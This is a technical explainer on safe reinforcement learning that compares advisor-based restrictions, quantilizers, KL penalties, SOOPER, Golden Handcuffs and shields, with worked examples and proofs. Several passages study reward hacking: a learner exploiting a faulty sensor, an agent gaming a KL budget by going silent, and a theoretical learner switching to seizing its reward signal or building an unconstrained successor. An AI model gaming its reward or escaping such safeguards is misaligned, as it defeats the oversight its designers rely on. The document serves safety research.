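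Keeping a frozen copy of the policy isn't enough if its use depends on an unreliable critic. Wang and colleagues tested Policy Expansion, which chooses between the frozen policy's action and the learner's according to their estimated values, and it did not reliably prevent the drop. Conservative algorithms such as InAC mostly avoided the drop but sometimes learned much less than Soft Actor-Critic. Their own method, Automatic Jump-Start, uses a performance estimate, updated during training, to choose which policy to follow at each step. It performed about as well as hand-tuned Jump-Start.

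## How much safety the restriction guarantees

An advisor that bars the right actions keeps the agent safe no matter what the learner has learned. To state this exactly, let $S$ be a set of states in which nothing harmful has happened. The advisor guards $S$ if, from every state in $S$, every action in the advisor's support (the actions to which it gives a probability above zero) leads only to states in $S$:

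$$s \in S,\quad \pi_A(a \mid s) > 0,\quad P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s' \in S$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the advisor guards $S$ and the agent starts in $S$, the agent never leaves $S$.

The proof that the agent always stays in $S$ is by induction over steps. The agent starts in $S$. Assume it is in $S$ at step $t$. Policy intersection gives each action the probability $\pi_L \pi_A / Z$, which is zero wherever $\pi_A$ is zero, so the agent can take only actions that the advisor allows. Every such action leads to a state in $S$, so the agent is also in $S$ at step $t+1$.

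The proof holds for any learner, including one that is untrained, has a badly mistaken critic or is trying to cause harm. It also holds for any other rule that never executes a barred action, but not for averaging, which can execute one. It requires the advisor to allow at least one action in every state of $S$, and the program to draw from the advisor when the two policies share no action.

Plisnier and colleagues reserve directives for rules that someone has proven safe. The proof is short for the robot on the table, which moves forward 0.005 of the table's width at a time and turns in place. Suppose a strip wider than one forward move runs along each edge, and the backup policy forces a turn whenever the robot is in a strip and moving forward would bring it closer to that strip's edge. Outside the strips, the robot is too far from any edge to go over it in one move, and inside a strip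 it can move forward only if that takes it no closer to the edge. Every allowed action therefore keeps the robot on the table.

### Choosing which states to guard

To guarantee safety, an advisor must bar actions that make later harm unavoidable, as well as those that cause harm on the next step. For example, a cart is moving at three cells per step towards a drop at the end of its track, and it can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it brakes at once, it moves two cells, then one, then stops, so it needs three free cells. With only two free cells left, it can survive the next step but will fall on the step after that whatever it does. An advisor that bars only the final move over the drop would let the cart reach a state where every action is barred.

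When there are finitely many states and actions, a program can find the states from which an advisor can keep the agent safe. It starts with all the harmless states and bars every action that might lead out of them. It then removes any state with no allowed action left, bars the actions that might lead to the removed states, and repeats until nothing changes. For the cart, this removes the state with speed three and two free cells, then any state from which the cart can't avoid reaching it. The program needs a list of every state each action can lead to, including unlikely ones. On ice where the agent may slip sideways, an action that usually moves it straight ahead can still land it in a hole beside the path.

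Sometimes every action carries a small risk of leaving $S$. If that risk is at most $p$ for each allowed action, the chance of leaving within $T$ steps is at most $Tp$ for any learner. With a risk of one in a million per step, the chance of leaving within 100,000 steps is at most 10%. The bound $p$ must hold even for the riskiest allowed action, since the learner may come to choose it every time.

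Lim and colleagues call the assumption that their advisor stays in a safe set "primarily conceptual" because it can be hard to ensure. In practice, they accept a small probability of unsafe states. The advisor they fitted to safe recordings may allow actions that lead outside the recorded states, so they train only on the recordings and don't let it act in the environment. Their hand-designed advisors for continuous actions add Gaussian noise to the controller's output, so these advisors can't rule out any motor setting.

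### What a learner can do with soft advice

Soft advice bars nothing, so it gives no such guarantee. Change the ledge advisor's probabilities for slow, fast and jump to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Acting alone, it jumps once in a hundred attempts. Now imagine that the robot's reward comes from a speed sensor that registers a fall as very fast walking. The learner comes to favour jumping, and its probabilities become 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. The products are 0.0045, 0.00045 and 0.0099, which sum to 0.01485, so the agent jumps with probability

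$$\frac{0.0099}{0.01485} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The advisor gives slow 90 times as much weight as jump, but the learner gives jump 198 times as much weight as slow. If the learner's ratio were higher, the agent would jump even more often. A learner can override soft advice, which helps when the advice is poor but makes such advice unsuitable as a safety limit.

The excess over the advisor does have a simple formula. Dividing the executed probability by the advisor's gives

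$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_A(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_L(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \le \frac{1}{Z(s)}$$

because $\pi_L$ is at most 1. In the example, $1/Z$ is about 67.3, and the jump has become 66.7 times as likely as under the advisor alone. But $Z$ depends on the learner. As the learner's probability of jumping approaches 1, $Z$ approaches 0.01, and the limit on the executed probability of jumping rises to $0.01/0.01 = 1$, which is no limit at all.

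A designer could turn this into a real limit by setting a minimum for $Z$ and drawing actions from the advisor alone whenever $Z$ falls below it. With a minimum of 0.1, no action could become more than ten times as likely as under the advisor, so the agent would jump at most 10% of the time. In the example, $Z$ is far below 0.1, so the agent would follow the advisor and jump with probability 1%.

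### How allowed steps add up

A limit on each step can still permit disaster over several steps. Suppose the robot falls off a platform if it takes five steps in a row towards the edge. The advisor steps towards the edge with probability 0.1 each time and otherwise steps back. Acting alone, it takes those five steps with probability $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. A learner that favours the edge with probability 0.99 changes the executed probability of each step to

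$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 0.917$$

and the robot falls with probability $0.917^5$, about 65%. The value of $Z$ at each step is 0.108, so a minimum of 0.1 would never bring in the advisor. The limit on the excess is multiplied at every step, and after five steps it is $(1/0.108)^5$, or about 68,000.

This advisor would also pass most ordinary tests. If an engineer ran it alone for 1,000 attempts, they would have a 99% chance of seeing no fall. The test measures how often the advisor takes the dangerous path, but the guarantee depends on whether the advisor allows that path at all. If the advisor gave the fifth step zero probability and left the other four as they are, no learner could make the robot fall.

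### Quantilizers

*Quantilization* limits the excess directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the advisor's actions by how good the agent expects them to be, keeps the best fraction $q$, measured by the advisor's probability, and draws one of those actions at random. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, keeps the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities under the advisor add up to 0.1.

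With advice of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a faulty sensor that ranks jumping first and walking fast second, those two actions fill the best tenth exactly. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 90% chance of walking fast and a 10% chance of jumping. The general rule is that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the advisor. It follows that for any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_A(a)\,c(a)$$

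where $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer's policy. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. If the advisor's expected harm is small, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of jumping, faulty sensor | True average reward, faulty sensor | Average reward, correct sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (advisor alone) | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.36 |
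| 0.1 | 0.10 | -2.30 | 2.80 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | -50.00 | 3.00 |

A smaller fraction $q$ leads to higher reward if the agent's ranking is right and greater loss if it's wrong. Taylor showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm does better by the agent's own estimate. Any action could be the harmful one, so a rule keeps to the limit only if it never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the advisor policy. The best such rule raises the highest-ranked actions to that maximum until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

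*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the reward omits harm that averages $k$ under the advisor, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its measured performance minus $k/q$. A strategy that uses even one action outside the advisor's support has no such guarantee, because the advisor's record contains no evidence about that action. The guarantee also fails if the reward can omit unlimited benefits as well as harms. The advisor might offset an omitted loss on one action with an omitted gain on another, and a quantilizer might keep the first action and drop the second.

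Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In each task, the quantilizer ranked recorded games by the flawed reward and learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary learner leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary learners at the intended goal in all three tasks.

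Plain imitation was harder to beat. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer that imitated the best 1% of games did much better than one that imitated all of them. On the pinball task and on a third task with a car between two hills, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The pinball result is awkward for the theory because pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the program saw only samples from the demonstrators and that its neural network could only approximate the selected games, so both could have introduced errors.

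### The limit over a whole task

The factor $1/q$ applies to each choice, so the guarantee depends on whether the agent chooses single steps or whole plans. On the platform, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses step by step and ranks the edge first will step towards it every time and fall, because that step makes up exactly the best tenth of the advisor's policy. The advisor would produce the fatal five-step plan once in 100,000 attempts, so a quantilizer that chooses complete plans picks it at most once in 10,000.

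Choosing whole plans is difficult when a task is long and its outcomes are uncertain, and an agent that works for years will still make many separate choices. MIRI's summary says that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses the problem of repeated games for tasks with a finite number of states. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward at individual steps, and limits the total harm rather than the harm from each choice. It also proves that the resulting policy need only consider the current state, and that a program can compute the policy in a reasonable time. The proof covers harm that depends on a combination of past steps only if the description of the state records them.

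A different restriction limits the total KL divergence from the advisor, the measure of departure introduced with Safe-Support Q-Learning, given here in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one rare event far more likely. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans has a KL divergence from its advisor of at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, and it chooses the fatal plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Another policy with the same limit of 2.3 nats could choose the fatal plan about 25% of the time and follow the advisor otherwise. To choose it every time, a policy would need a limit of $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ nats.

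The KL divergence is infinite for any policy that takes an action the advisor gives zero probability, so any finite limit rules such actions out. Limits on some other measures can allow them. Total variation distance, for example, measures only how much probability has moved between actions. With a limit of 0.1, the learner could move a probability of 0.1 from walking slowly to jumping, even if the advisor gives jumping zero probability.

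### When the advisor is a learned imitation

The safety that a KL limit provides depends on the policy it refers to. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied the case where that policy is a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. They argue that a sufficiently capable learner could stay close to such a model and still do things that those people would never do.

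A learner can be close to the model but far from the people the model learned from. Suppose a person on the ledge never jumps, and a model learns from watching them. The model can't be certain, so it gives jumping a probability of 1%. It's still a good model, since the person's divergence from it is only about 0.01 nats. A learner that copies the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the learner sometimes jumps.

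The main theorem concerns an idealized model called Solomonoff induction. It gives some initial weight to every computer program that could have produced the observed behaviour, and each extra bit of a program's length halves that weight. For each of these programs and any event $E$ that has never happened before, such as a particular warning light coming on, there is another program that behaves identically until $E$ and then switches to pursuing reward. All the evidence so far comes from before $E$, so it fits both programs equally well.

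The twin is longer only by the instructions for recognising $E$ and pursuing reward. If those instructions take 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. After $E$ happens, the model therefore gives at least about a millionth of its probability to the reward-seeking behaviour, and a learner that adopts this behaviour pays at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in KL divergence. In general, for any reward target $v$ below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds the target after $E$ and whose KL divergence, in bits, is at most about

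$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $x$, $U$ is the goal, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the model gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The third term is there because the policy search needs that number as an input.

The expression doesn't depend on how much time passes after $E$, because the learner incurs the penalty for switching only once and can then follow the new behaviour indefinitely. It doesn't depend on the amount of training data either. More data makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

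This result depends on several assumptions, so it is not a prediction about real systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but training might not find it. The result matters for safety only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the learner is capable enough to find that behaviour. The theorem also assumes a model that can't rule anything out. If someone has verified an advisor's zero probabilities, the twins don't affect them.

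### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received each rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

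The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit more replies into the conversation. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, silence added almost no divergence, because the original model assigned a high probability to more silence in a conversation that was already silent. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less consistently.

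With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a pattern that the original model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from the people's than from that of the model that imitated them. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

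Making conversations longer with the same total allowance did not make the agent more natural. Compared with shorter conversations, silence was about as common with 10 nats and more common with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. The per-token figure is easy to monitor, but it can therefore look reassuringly low even when the model has moved permanently to a different kind of behaviour.

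The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little. It also leaves out one step of the theory. The theorem requires the reward-seeking twin to be simple because it earns the most reward. Silence was simple and probably did earn the most reward, but that wasn't why it was simple. The runs do show that a real imitator gives enough probability to simple, unnatural behaviour for a learner to find it and make it permanent.

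### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model of the person on the ledge gives the three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, the pessimistic imitator gives 0.85, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 0.95, and with the remaining 5% probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

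If the plausible set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy therefore diverges no more from the person than from the imitator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Unlike an ordinary imitator, this one also gives zero probability to actions the person would never take, so those actions stay barred.

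The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time, but nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator. An obvious approximation is to train several neural networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

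Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar plans instead of requiring it to stay close to an imitator. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for a large negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. If the value it predicts falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

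Proofs show that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own reward-seeking policy never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. The mentors must know a safe action but needn't recognise every danger. Like the 2024 theorem, these results apply to an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly, and they don't protect against events that take a long program to describe.

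### The KL penalty in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, called the reference model. The training objective penalizes divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues cite ChatGPT as the best-known example, and in 2024 they wrote that all leading language models were trained this way. That is no longer true of all published methods. DeepSeek's R1 (2025), a model trained to reason through problems, kept a KL penalty of this kind. DAPO, a training method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published two months later, removed it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

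The case for removing the penalty is strongest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, because the reward is then harder to exploit than another model's opinion. However, the 2026 analysis by Cao and colleagues used a penalty to stabilise learning from another policy's data. Without a penalty, training may still limit how far each update moves the model from its recent version, but many small updates can add up to a large change. Periodically replacing the reference with the latest model has a similar effect. If each round lets a behaviour become ten times as likely, five rounds could turn a 1-in-100,000 behaviour into a certainty.

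Even a permanent penalty differs from barring an action, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. As the derivation for Safe-Support Q-Learning showed, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ chooses each action with probability proportional to the reference's probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose that on the ledge the reference walks slowly with probability 0.90, walks fast with probability 0.09 and jumps with probability 0.01, and that the correct rewards for walking slowly and fast are 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy jumps half the time if the faulty sensor reports a reward of about 6 for jumping, and 98% of the time if it reports 10. With $\beta = 10$, the sensor would have to report about 47 before the agent jumped half the time, but with a working sensor the agent would walk fast only 11% of the time, barely more than the reference does. If the reference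 gave jumping a probability of zero, the agent would never jump, whatever the sensor reported.

Cohen and colleagues ran into this trade-off in practice. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn, so they built a fixed allowance into the network instead.

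A KL penalty, like a penalty in the reward, acts only through training, whereas policy intersection changes the probabilities before the model draws its next token. A developer could apply policy intersection to a language model by setting some token probabilities to exactly zero, which the reference model almost never does. This would prevent the model from ever producing a particular symbol. It would be much less effective against harmful answers, because harmless words can form harmful instructions, and a ban would have to depend on the whole text so far to block the word that completes them.

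## Handing control to the advisor only when danger is predicted

Policy intersection restricts the learner at every step, even when no available action could do harm. An alternative is to let the learner act freely until a test predicts danger, then hand control to the frozen advisor. The tabletop backup policy worked this way, using a simple rule about the robot's position as its test. Newer methods predict danger with a model of the environment, so they can also permit actions the advisor would never take.

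### A budget for harm

Wendl and colleagues call their 2026 algorithm SOOPER, short for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL. It measures harm separately from reward. Every action has a cost, which may be zero, and the designer sets a budget for the total cost of an episode. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the cost of the episode so far.
2. It draws a proposed action from the learner's policy.
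3. It makes a cautious estimate of the further cost if the agent took this action and the advisor controlled every step after it.
4. It adds the two figures. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the advisor takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has spent 4. An action with an estimate of 5 brings the total to 9, so the agent may take it. An action with an estimate of 7 brings the total to 11, so the advisor takes over.

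With discounting, an action passes the test if

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$, $d$ is the budget and $Q_c$ is a critic that estimates cost instead of reward. The action itself can be one the advisor would never choose, as long as the advisor could still bring the episode to an affordable end afterwards. The estimate assumes that the advisor stays in control, which is why SOOPER doesn't return control to the learner after a takeover.

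The estimate comes from a learned model that predicts the next state and how far off the prediction might be. Finding the worst outcome consistent with the data would take too much computation, so the program adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every step. The estimate of 7, for example, might be 3 for expected cost plus 4 for uncertainty. If later data reduces the uncertainty penalty to 1, the estimate falls to 4 and the action passes with a total of 8.

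The agent can't try an action that fails the test, so this data has to come from similar actions. If a robot has often walked at one speed, the model can predict the result of walking slightly faster. Trying that speed then improves the prediction for the next higher speed, and the range of permitted speeds grows. To encourage this, SOOPER gives the learner a bonus during simulated practice for going where the model is uncertain.

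### Teaching the learner to need the advisor less

The learner practises inside the model, where dangerous actions do no harm. If an action fails the takeover test, the simulated episode ends, and the learner's final reward is a cautious estimate of what the advisor would have earned from that point on.

Suppose a risky route earns 2 before the advisor takes over, and the advisor would then earn another 3. The learner values this route at 5. It will prefer a route that earns 8 without a takeover, but if the best such route earns only 4, it will correctly accept the takeover. If the takeover instead gave a final reward of zero, the learner would value the risky route at only 2 and avoid the advisor too often.

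Without these endings, the learner might complete the risky route in its model and collect a reward of 12. In the real environment, the advisor would keep interrupting it, and the learner would never find out why by practicing in the model. Wendl and colleagues tested a version without the endings on the cart-and-pole task and a simulated race car, and its costs stayed high. With the endings, costs fell and the advisor took over less often as training went on.

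As with Q-learning, every real step provides useful data, including the steps after a takeover.

### What the two theorems promise

The safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The other theorem limits cumulative regret, the sum of shortfalls described in the first section. After $N$ episodes this sum is at most of order

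$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment from that amount of data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, multiplying the number of episodes by 100 would multiply the bound on total regret by 10, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode would fall to a tenth. $\Gamma$ does grow, however, and the average shrinks to zero only if it grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$. This requires very smooth dynamics, in which similar actions in similar states have similar results.

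Both theorems assume that the advisor is safe and that the model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated margins of error. In practice, SOOPER estimates these margins from the disagreement among several neural networks, which could all miss the same hazard.

The regret theorem also requires that, from every state, the advisor would incur no more cost than the best safe policy. Suppose the best route crosses a narrow bridge that the learner could cross safely, but the advisor would fall if it took over halfway. The test will block this route. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases SOOPER converges only to the best policy among those that always let the advisor take over safely.

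The safety proof also appears to have a gap. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff, and each step carries a 1% chance of a fall that costs 500. The advisor would walk away from the cliff at no cost. The estimated cost of one more step along the cliff is $0.01 \times 500 = 5$, which is below the budget of 10, so the test allows the step. If the robot doesn't fall, it has incurred no cost, so the test allows the next step too. Over 100 steps, the robot has a 63% chance of falling and an expected cost of about 317, even though the model is exact and the advisor is safe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, the expected cost is still about 249.

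The test counts the cost already incurred but not the risks already taken. The proof bounds the cost of a takeover by averaging over the lucky and unlucky results of the previous action. In the cliff example, however, the advisor takes over only after an unlucky result, and after a lucky one the learner takes another risk. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise rather than a fixed chance of falling, but the same problem could arise if that noise sometimes pushed a robot over an edge.

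One possible fix is to subtract the expected extra cost of each action from the budget, whether or not the harm occurs. The first step along the cliff would then use 5 of the 10, and the test would block the second step.

### SAILR, the forerunner

Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced a similar method, SAILR, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021). SAILR compares the estimated risk of the learner's proposed action with the risk of following a backup policy. If the difference, called the advantage, is too large, the backup policy acts instead. The learner trains on a modified version of the task in which an intervention ends the episode, so it can use any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

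SAILR's guarantee covers the learned policy's performance and safety in the original task. It compares the learned policy with any other policy, but weakens the more often that other policy would trigger an intervention. If the best policy regularly enters states where the backup policy steps in, the guarantee gives little assurance that the learner will come close to it. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR doesn't ensure that interventions become rare. In SOOPER, they become rarer as the model's uncertainty shrinks. With SAILR, the designer must also choose the final reward after an intervention, whereas SOOPER estimates it from the advisor's performance.

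### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which balance reward against a cost limit but don't guarantee safety during training. The five simulated tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart and making a humanoid walk. The researchers trained each advisor under altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, then had every method start from that advisor and keep learning under the true physics.

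SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it did at least as well as every other method that stayed within the limit. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and usually averaged costs over 128 episodes. These results support the claim about average cost, but they don't rule out individual episodes with high costs.

In another version of the cart-and-pole task, the agent received three consecutive 64-by-64 greyscale images instead of exact positions. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and came close to the best performance. It also stayed within the limits when the researchers added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum command to every action, although none of the advisors had trained with such errors.

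The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy at impact, so the cost limit allowed gentle contact, but a fast crash counted heavily against it. The advisor came from a physics simulator. Across five seeds, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the advisor's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In a second test, the researchers trained the advisor on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

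A further experiment shows that the advisor was useful as a starting point for learning as well as a backup in emergencies. A simulated robot had to reach a target half the size of the one on which its advisor had trained. When the learner began as a copy of the advisor, SOOPER learned quickly. When the learner began from scratch and used the advisor only as a backup, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. SAILR, whose learner also began as a copy of the advisor but whose backup was a hand-written braking policy, met the safety limit but learned more slowly. Because SAILR differed from SOOPER in both its algorithm and its backup policy, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the slower learning.

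### Mentors and golden handcuffs

The "Golden Handcuffs" agent of Ebtekar and Cohen, introduced in the previous section, has no separate measure of cost. It calls a mentor when its expected reward falls to $-1$ or below. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving the large negative reward $-L$ at every step from now on, and rewards are otherwise at most 1, its expected average reward is at most

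$$(1-p)(1) + p(-L) = 1-(L+1)p$$

This falls to $-1$ once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, so with $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough. The agent checks its expected reward again after the mentor takes one action, whereas SOOPER's advisor keeps control until the episode ends.

The agent is Bayesian, so it weighs many possible models of its environment and updates the weights as evidence arrives. Its own policy maximises expected reward under these beliefs and doesn't experiment for the sake of learning. Exploration comes from rollouts, which are stretches in which a randomly chosen mentor acts and the agent observes the results. If no mentor is in control at step $t$, a rollout begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

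These rollouts take up a slowly shrinking share of the agent's time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the average gap between rollouts is about 100. The mentors would therefore still control about 70% of steps. Around the billionth step, they would control about 26%.

Besides the guarantee that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how often it needs a mentor for safety. Over its whole existence, however long, the expected number of such steps is at most

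$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment. If $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps.

The safety theorem described earlier, that the agent's own policy won't be the first to cause an event $E$, holds if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C$ is an unknown constant. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$ and so doubles the limit on how often the agent may need a mentor. Protection against more complicated dangers may therefore require far more supervision. The protection also weakens after an event has happened, so if a mentor causes an accident, the theorem may no longer rule out the agent causing the next one.

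The agent can't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. By the same theorem, it won't achieve something that is easy to describe but beyond every mentor's ability. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that a mentor may have to take over in a situation that the agent's earlier actions created. The agent might even build a successor without this constraint, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. No experiments yet show how a practical version would behave.

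### Shields

A shield uses a formal model of the environment and a precise safety rule to calculate which actions to allow. Bista traces its use in reinforcement learning to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the shield can mask the unsafe ones. If the actions lie on a continuous scale, it can replace an unsafe action with an allowed one.

The method in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model that gives the probability of every next state after every action. The safety rule might say that the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. A program then calculates the risk of breaking the rule within the next $h$ steps:

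$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1), \qquad \text{risk}(s,h) = \min_a \text{risk}(s,a,h)$$

Taking the minimum assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the safest one.

In an example from Rieder and colleagues, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will move to position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps. The shield therefore allows only braking. With a threshold of zero and no limit on the number of steps, this calculation gives the same result as the procedure used earlier for the cart.

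A threshold above zero brings back the problem of the cliff. Each step along the edge carries a 1% risk if the robot then walks away, so a 1% threshold allows every one of them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead considers a limit $p$ on the probability of harm over the whole run, and allows for uncertainty in the model's probabilities. One of its theorems concerns how much freedom such a shield leaves the learner. Under certain conditions on the model, every policy that meets the limit has a close counterpart that the shield permits. The total variation distance between the two is at most

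$$\varepsilon = \frac{e}{e+p-b}$$

where $e$ is the largest numerical error in the calculated risks and $b$ is the calculated risk at the start. If $e = 0.001$, $p = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, the distance is at most 2.4%. With exact calculations it is zero, so an exact shield doesn't force the learner to give up any policy that meets the limit.

Obtaining the model is usually harder than running the calculation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model and the shield automatically for small grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. In another, it has to avoid an opponent, and the tool computes the shield for the opponent's most dangerous possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The tool can generate the model because the program already contains the rules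 of the game. For a physical machine, an engineer has to write the model or estimate it from data.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach and updates the shield as new data arrives. If the early model wrongly marks an action as dangerous, the agent can correct the mistake only by collecting data that the shield doesn't allow. The paper calls this trade-off between safety and exploration particularly challenging. SOOPER avoids some of this difficulty by learning about an action from similar ones, but a model that treats every state and action separately can't do that.

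A shield can also be hard for a person to check, because it is often a table with thousands of states. Rieder and colleagues make it easier to inspect by producing a series of decision trees. One sorts states by how dangerous they are, another shows which actions are allowed in the current situation, and a third traces what could follow from a blocked action. In their experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. However, the trees come from the same model as the shield, so they can't reveal a hazard that the model omits.

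### How these methods compare with multiplication

The methods differ most in what the designer must know beforehand.

| Method | Needed in advance | Actions allowed beyond the advisor's habits | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | An advisor that bars every dangerous action | Actions the advisor rarely takes, but none that it bars | A wrongly barred action stays barred, and a wrongly allowed one may become common |
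| SOOPER | A safe advisor, a measure of cost and a model with reliable margins of error | Any action whose estimated cost fits the budget | The model may be overconfident, and small risks can add up |
| Golden Handcuffs | Safe mentors and rewards that are normally high | Any action that leaves expected reward high enough | Complicated dangers may go unnoticed, and harmless new actions may be blocked |
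| Shield | A model that includes every relevant hazard, and a safety rule | Any action whose calculated risk is low enough | The model may omit a hazard or overstate one |

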